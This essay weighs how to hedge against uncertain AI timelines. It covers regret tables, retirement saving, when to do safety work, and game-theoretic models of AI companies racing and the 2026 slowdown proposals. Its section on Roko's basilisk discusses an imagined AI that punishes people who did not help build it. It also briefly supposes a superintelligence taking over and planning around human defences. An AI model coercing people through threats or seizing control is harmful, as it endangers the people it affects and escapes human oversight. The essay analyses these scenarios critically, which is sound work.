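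In August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It also clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as technically feasible. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that, by January 2030, an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coders. His model's estimate was 70%, but he lowered it to account for factors the model omitted. Three months later, he and his colleagues estimated that the speedup due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

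Some evidence suggests that people who expected slow AI progress have made bigger mistakes than those who expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat slower, and company leaders slightly faster. Someone who assumed that whatever company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd says his own forecasts were also too slow.

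Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the best-known measures exaggerate what AI can do at work. According to data from inside OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. But the two sides are partly looking at different companies, since the November forecast depends on an estimate of Anthropic's speed and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released comparable figures.

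These revisions don't tell us which way the next one will go, because a forecaster who knew she would soon move her date closer should move it now. But they show that someone who follows the evidence carefully can still change her forecast by several years within a few months, so her plans need to allow for that.

### The table of regrets

The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. Suppose a person loses 10 by preparing needlessly and 60 by failing to prepare when it was needed, in whatever unit measures what they care about.

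| | AI comes early | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 0 | 10 |
| Don't prepare | 60 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that AI comes early. Preparing has an expected regret of (1 − p) × 10, and not preparing has an expected regret of p × 60. Preparing is better when

p × 60 > (1 − p) × 10, or p > 10/70,

which is about 14%. This is the ordinary threshold for a precaution, c/L, with c = 10 and L = 70. The missing preparation costs 60 instead of 70 because the person who skipped it at least saved the 10.

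Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so he should make this preparation if "early" means within five years. The median expert on the institute's panel should too if "early" means before 2039. People whose forecasts differ by a decade or more can often agree on preparations that take little money or effort.

They will disagree about expensive ones, as other figures show.

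| Preparation | Cost if needless | Cost if missing | Prepare if the chance of early AI is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | 1 | 60 | 1.6% |
| As in the first table | 10 | 60 | 14% |
| The same, but it averts only half the loss | 10 | 25 | 29% |
| Costly | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Costly and impossible to undo | 240 | 60 | 80% |

A decision you can reverse does less harm if your timeline is wrong. A student who takes a year's leave to work on AI safety can return to her degree if AI progress stalls. If she drops out instead and her university won't take her back, she may be unable to enter the profession she was studying for. Either choice prepares her equally well for early AI, but she needs to be much surer that it is coming to justify dropping out.

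The choice should depend on how likely early AI is. Choosing the act with the smallest worst-case regret ignores that probability. In the first table, it always means preparing, because the worst-case regret is 10 if you prepare and 60 if you don't. But if the chance of early AI is one in 1,000, preparing has an expected regret of 9.99 and not preparing has one of 0.06. Preparing at those odds repeats the mistake in Pascal's wager with finite numbers.

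In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says that one common error in this area is minimising regret instead of maximising impact. He means the feeling of regret. People dread spending years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete, but feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was bad. Minimising expected regret avoids this problem. Here, regret is the best available result in each column of the table minus the actual one, so the act with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected utility.

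### What do you lose if AI comes late?

Late arrival of AI is the dangerous case for someone who has stopped saving for retirement, though the usual wager treats it as harmless. Suppose she loses 10 if she saves needlessly, because she misses out on holidays and comforts, and 60 if she reaches old age without savings. She should stop saving only if the chance that her savings will be useless is above 60/70, or about 86%. The same numbers as before are now a reason to act as though AI will come late.

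Some prominent people have nevertheless stopped saving for retirement or told others they don't need to save. *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk told a podcast audience in January not to worry about saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "It won't matter." He expects AI and robots to give everyone whatever they want. Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, told The Atlantic that he had stopped saving because he doesn't expect the world to last until he retires.

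If Musk is wrong, he will still be comfortable because he is the world's richest man, but many of the people who heard him would not be. In a Federal Reserve survey that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, only 55% of American adults had an emergency fund covering three months of expenses. Nearly all financial professionals advise people to save.

Both men also leave out the possibility that AI takes people's jobs without either killing them or making everything free. Savings would then be worth more than usual, because wages would no longer pay the bills. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people who expect AI to automate their jobs soon to save more than it generally recommends. It also suggests that being able to change occupation quickly would probably help them even more than money.

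A person who expects superintelligence soon can still save something for retirement. In *Rational retirement plans*, a Less Wrong discussion, one reader answered the claim that superintelligence would probably arrive within 20 years by asking, "What if it doesn't?" The reader thought short timelines might justify saving less, but probably not stopping.

A simple model supports this. Suppose someone has $100 to divide between her working life and an equally long retirement, and her savings earn no interest. Suppose also that doubling her spending in either period always adds the same amount to her well-being. If q is the chance that her savings will still be useful, the best amount to save is $100 × q/(1 + q).

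| Chance that savings prove useless | Best amount to save |
|---|---|
| 0% | $50 |
| 30% | $41 |
| 50% | $33 |
| 90% | $9 |

Even at 90% she saves something, because the first few dollars would keep her from destitution if she is wrong. At 30%, which many people would consider alarmingly high, she cuts her savings by less than a fifth. The model leaves out state pensions, investment returns and much else, but these don't affect the main point that saving should fall gradually as doubts about the future grow, because the last dollar saved matters much less than the first.

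Where she keeps the money can make the decision easier to reverse. An American saver can withdraw her own contributions to a Roth IRA, a type of retirement account, at any time without tax or penalty. *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions that retirement accounts are also useful before retirement. Means tests in the United States generally ignore them, and a 401(k) protects her savings from creditors who win a lawsuit against her.

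There is little evidence that many people have taken Musk's advice. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* summarises a Business Insider poll of newsletter readers. Of the roughly 200 who replied, 6% said they would let AI take care of the future and about 94% said they would stick with saving. Readers who answer a newsletter poll aren't a representative sample, and they may not do what they say.

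Policies can also look foolish or harmful if the forecast behind them is wrong. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that a superintelligence might reduce most other dangers to humanity, so delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. Suppose ten more years of safety research would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 7%. The delay reduces the total risk only if the dangers a superintelligence would have prevented in those years, such as engineered pandemics, add less than three percentage points.

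Ord favours a moratorium on superintelligence but admits in the interview that it could backfire. It might provoke a backlash, and companies might keep buying chips and gather just below the permitted limit, ready to race as soon as the moratorium ended. But people might also get used to the moratorium and investors might lose interest, which would make it easier to maintain.

Loud warnings can also make later warnings less effective. Many people heard *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, although its creators meant it as an illustration. Ord worries that if 2027 passes uneventfully, the public will dismiss everyone who warned about AI, leaving them with less influence when the danger is closer. Anyone who makes a bold forecast to win support for early precautions should weigh that risk to their credibility.

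### Does early AI deserve extra weight?

Many people who work on AI safety focus on short timelines even if they think a later date is more likely. They argue that their work would matter more if AI came soon. Few people would have had time to join the field, so each would make a larger difference, and governments would be least prepared. The problems are also more concrete, because the dangerous systems would resemble those that researchers can already study.

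Suppose there is a 20% chance of early AI and an 80% chance of late AI, and that a year of work does five times as much good if AI comes early. Work aimed at early AI then has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at late AI. In this case, early AI deserves more attention even though it is only a quarter as likely.

The usual reply is that rushed work is less likely to succeed. If the lack of time halves the good that early work does, its expected value falls to 0.5 and the advantage disappears. Zvi says he has not seen a plan that would make things likely to go well if someone builds superintelligence in 2027. He concludes that people need more time. If he is right, the most useful work for short timelines may be persuading companies and governments to slow down.

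But work with a low chance of success can still be worthwhile. Its value, like that of a donation to safety research, depends on how much it changes the odds. A researcher can't work out where she can change the odds most just from knowing that they are worse if AI comes early.

Ord accepts that work now is more valuable because it is neglected, and says that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He still thinks people in the field may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early AI. He once decided against writing another book because AI might arrive before it had any effect. A book takes about five years to have an impact, including planning, writing and publishing. If there is a one in five chance of transformative AI in that period, the book keeps about 80% of its value. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight.

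The same calculation applies to doing a doctorate, starting an organisation or working up to a senior civil service post. In the interview, Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% to 50% of its expected value because of AI. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the quick alternative is still at least five times as good after that loss. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

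Slow projects can have such large effects because they grow. In 2009 Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. Most new organisations never grow like that, so a founder should base estimates on the average result instead of the best one.

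Work aimed at early AI can also lose value if AI comes late. A proposal designed for today's leading companies and the current American president may be useless in 2035, when the leading companies, the president and the kind of AI may all be different. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

Ord had made a more general version of this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). People are "nearsighted" about distant dangers, so a researcher who starts early may work on the wrong problem, or on one that better tools would later make easy. He thought specific research in 2014 could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Training, choosing a better direction and recruiting others are more valuable when done early, because the benefits last longer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of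 work in later years.

Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Hiring more people does little to shorten such a sequence, so a field that waits until the danger is obvious may not be able to catch up by spending more. Ord was less sure how much this dependence between stages mattered.

In 2014, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and Ord advised the field to spend the next decade mainly on training, setting its direction and growing. That decade is over, and if such AI may now be only a few years away, the difficulty of foreseeing which research will be useful is a weaker reason to postpone specific projects. New recruits also have less time to contribute enough to justify the effort of finding them. Ord's argument therefore supports more direct work now than it did then, although someone who shares his median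 estimate of 2038 still has good reason to both do direct work and build the field.

### What is waiting worth?

A person who can't decide may prefer to wait for better evidence. This is often sensible for expensive steps, but it depends on whether the evidence will arrive in time. Suppose the chance of early AI is 40% and missing preparation costs 60. In a year she will learn whether AI is coming early, but preparation that starts a year late averts only half of that loss of 60. Her expected regrets are:

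| | Prepare now | Wait a year, then decide | Never prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless preparation costs 10 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Needless preparation costs 60 | 36 | 12 | 24 |

She should take the cheap step now. Waiting a year to decide on the expensive one is much better than taking it now or giving up on it, because she pays the 60 only if she turns out to need the preparation. But if the year brings no useful evidence, or brings it too late to act on, waiting is no better than never preparing.

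Ord expects the uncertainty about transformative AI to last until it is nearly here, when only hasty responses will be possible. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its forecast. The project replied that the range should narrow on average but could also widen. The forecasters would probably become more confident if AI seemed to be coming sooner, whereas their estimates would spread over more years if it seemed to be coming later.

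Nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, but smaller questions may be easier to settle. A worker can find out within a year whether AI is taking over the routine parts of her job. She may therefore do well to wait before paying for retraining, as long as she decides what would change her mind and checks the evidence.

In the meantime she can choose steps that help on any timeline. Ord recommended building up money, skills, supporters and political influence, since people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends studying the risks, working on AI safety and governance, and speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Zvi similarly rejects any plan that would run out of time if superintelligence came in 2027, and any plan that fails if nothing decisive happens that year.

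Few plans do equally well in both cases, and sometimes it's best to make two. Ord imagines a mayor whose town lies near a volcano. Some experts think it could erupt within a year, while others expect it to take ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. It should also start on the earthworks, or it will have wasted a decade if the volcano stays quiet that long.

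In the interview, Ord recommends that some people in AI safety specialise in AI arriving early and others in AI arriving late, as long as somebody covers each possibility. This works because they share a goal, so those who guessed wrong still benefit from the work of those who guessed right. Someone deciding whether to save for her own retirement has no colleagues to cover the other possibility, so she has to hedge by herself.

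## How does hedging against AI risk differ from obeying the basilisk?

A mayor who plans an evacuation in case a volcano erupts and a donor who pays an imaginary AI both give something up now to avoid a disaster later. The mayor's plan has no effect on whether the volcano erupts, but the donor's willingness to pay can invite the threat, because a blackmailer chooses victims partly by whether he expects them to pay.

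### Hazards and threats

Game theorists call the mayor's problem a decision against nature. The danger is a hazard, which does not depend on how anyone expects the mayor to respond to it. If a house has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year, the owner can put that figure straight into the threshold rule, because insuring the house does not make a fire likelier. (Some insured owners grow careless, but that is a change in the owner, which insurers can discourage by making her pay part of any loss.)

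A threat has to be analyzed as a game because the person making it responds to the victim's policy. Suppose an executive's chance of being kidnapped this year is one in 10,000 if kidnappers think her company will never pay, and one in 1,000 if they know it has ransom insurance. Buying the insurance publicly makes kidnapping ten times more likely. For this reason, insurers usually require customers to keep such coverage secret.

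Roko's AI makes a threat, because it would punish people only to influence what they do. A superintelligence that took over because its goals conflicted with ours would also be an agent, and it might plan around people's defences. But to someone deciding today whether to fund safety research, it would still be a hazard rather than a threat, because it would not be attacking her for her policy on donations.

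### Four tests

A precaution that costs c and changes the probability of a loss L from p to q is worth taking when (p − q) × L > c. Pascal's wager and the basilisk draw attention to the size of L. Four questions about the rest of the formula help to separate a sensible hedge from a wager of that kind:

1. Is there evidence for the probability apart from the story? Without any, p is whatever number the storyteller can persuade people to accept.
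2. Is the opposite scenario about as likely? The many-gods objection applies here, because a danger that the precaution brings on can cancel the one it averts.
3. Is the cost limited and reversible? If so, c is small, and a person who turns out to be wrong can stop paying it.
4. Does the act reduce the danger or help to create it? If it helps to create the danger, q is higher than p, and a larger L makes the act worse.

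An expensive precaution can still be worthwhile if the risk is high enough, as the table of regrets showed. Failing the fourth test is more serious, because the act then needs some other benefit to justify it.

| | Funding safety research | Paying to speed up AI for fear of punishment | Building a dangerous AI first because someone else will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence apart from the story | Some, though people dispute the probability | None | Rivals exist and are working on it |
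| Opposite scenario | Research might speed up AI, which people can check | An AI that punishes helpers | The builder's own AI causes the disaster |
| Cost | Limited, and a donor can stop | All her spare income, in Roko's version | Perhaps impossible to undo |
| Effect on the danger | Probably reduces it | Helps to create it | Depends on how rivals respond |

The frightened donor does worst on the fourth test. The AI can punish people only if someone builds it, so her donation makes the punishment she fears more likely. She might answer that the AI will be built whatever she does, and that she only wants to be on good terms with it. AI developers give a more respectable version of the same answer.

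### "Someone will build it anyway"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that Sam Altman of OpenAI has also said democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do. They identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first could dominate everyone else, that a country's security depends on who controls it first, and that some rival is racing or soon will be.

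Amodei gives a further reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says he thinks a careful company at the front of the field can get the others to adopt safer practices. He calls this a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

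In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi replies that Anthropic is inducing others to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices, which he considers woefully inadequate. The disagreement is partly about whether Anthropic's example reduces risk by more than the extra competition increases it. If its example lowered the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8% and the competition added one percentage point, the risk would be 9%, and the world would be safer with the company in it. If the competition added three points instead, the risk would be 11%, and the world would be safer without it. I know of no good measurement of either effect.

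### A hedge that brings about what it fears

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, model the case for it as a prisoner's dilemma between two companies or countries, A and B. Each pair of payoffs lists A's first, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is better for A whatever B does. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. A would race here even if A were certain that B would hold back, so racing is not really a hedge.

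But these payoffs barely account for catastrophe. Suppose that if either side races, the risk of disaster lowers each side's expected payoff by 2 units.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

Now A should hold back if B does and race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither runs off after a hare. Racing is now a hedge because it protects A from a payoff of −2.

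Let h be the chance that B holds back. A can expect 3h − 2(1 − h) from holding back and 2h from racing, so holding back is better only if h is above two-thirds. If each side thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, racing is worth 1.2 and holding back is worth 1. Both race and get 0, even though each thought the other would probably hold back. Each can then cite the other's racing as proof that it was right to hedge.

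*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a terrible disaster would not stop the players from racing, because a loss that falls on everyone appears in every player's payoffs and cancels out. In the table, this is true when B races. A loses 2 units to the disaster either way, and would still race if the loss were 200. It is not true when B holds back, because A can then avoid the disaster by holding back too.

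The cancellation also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If two racers cut so many corners that the disaster lowers each side's payoff by 5 instead of 2, A gets −3 from joining the race and −2 from staying out, so A should stay out even if B races. There are reasons to expect some added danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing would leave less time to make AI safe and would encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

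People seem to race partly from fear of falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but built up a private risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind could all produce unsafe choices, and that participants' attitudes to risk did not fully explain them. The game did not include a shared catastrophe, so it is better evidence about competitive pressure than about how people would act if everyone's survival were at stake.

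### Which game are the companies playing?

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone enforces it, whereas in a stag hunt each side needs only enough assurance that the other will cooperate. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of dilemmas for testing AI models, also classes races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, but it classes the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

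Some company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Such statements are easy to make, but both men are at least denying that they would rather keep going while others pause, which is the preference that drives the prisoner's dilemma.

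*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. While the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops. A firm that stops still earns money from the technology it already has.

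If each firm can see at once when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue alone. If the firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. When each firm thinks its rival may be a fanatic who will never stop, low trust always leads to disaster, while intermediate trust can lead to either an immediate stop or disaster. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly detect its rival's stop may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first.

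### Who says AI is inevitable?

The belief that rivals will never hold back can therefore help make itself true. In Defector, Burneko accuses AI insiders of encouraging this belief by moving the discussion from whether to build AI to how to build it. Amodei makes a similar move when he writes that the size of the risk depends on the builders' choices, so the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "inevitable", but later rejects the belief that doom is inevitable as "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". He should also take seriously the worry that believing someone will build AI anyway could be self-fulfilling.

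The plausibility of that belief depends on how many possible builders there are. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, and warns that the least cautious could decide the outcome for everyone. If each of the 72 had an independent 99% chance of holding back, the chance that they all would is only about 48%. If only four had the money and computers to succeed, that chance would be 96%. So an agreement among a few leading developers could achieve a great deal, at least until the technology became cheap enough for others.

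Burneko goes too far when he says that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly do not want AI slowed. Six weeks before his column, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they blamed "intense competitive pressure" for keeping any company or country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives signed it too. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace immediately. Burneko could therefore fairly reply that most of the signatories were still building.

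### The 2026 proposals to slow down together

The companies' leaders went further in September. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Amodei published the first of his two essays on 12 September, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

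Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The evaluators matter most for the stag hunt because they could tell each company whether its rivals were keeping their commitments. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for other companies to do the same.

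He also wrote that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because studying the dangers of AI on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that today's models are good enough to learn from, so an extra year or two would now be useful.

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law barring a much more capable model from helping to develop its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had already postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks and adopted its own 14-day waiting period. These hedges require little sacrifice and can be reversed, but they are also easy to abandon. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented them as experiments, not permanent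 commitments. The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Huamani and Chan's *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the administration's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford but startups can't. Amodei would apply the law only to the most advanced developers, which partly answers this complaint. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), there were still no new laws or real enforcement eleven weeks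 after his first essay.

It is also unclear how much restraint Amodei wants. In January he said he would prefer a pause that every competitor joined, but in November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Zvi asks him to say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone. If Amodei thinks it would not, his disagreement with those who want a full stop is not only about trust.

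### Where the comparison with the basilisk breaks down

Burneko's comparison of the AI race to the basilisk is partly right. In both the race and the popular version of the basilisk, the expectation that AI will arrive becomes a reason to build it. People who act on that reason help make the expectation true, and they could escape if enough of them refused.

But the companies fear rivals that exist now, not a future agent. They can observe these rivals' chips, staff and published models. A company that falls behind may lose its customers, and a country may lose a war, without anyone carrying out a pointless punishment. The fear may be exaggerated, but it is based on evidence, and there has never been evidence of this kind for the basilisk.

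The rivals can also inspect one another's work, which nobody can do with an imaginary AI, and they can talk to one another and change their plans in response to what the others do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own restraint and diplomacy can influence what its opponent does.

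One person can refuse the basilisk by herself, because an AI gains nothing by threatening someone who will not give in. But if one company refuses to race, its rival may build the dangerous AI anyway, leaving the company with the −2 in the table. The company therefore has more reason to offer to slow down if the others do, and to let them check that it has.
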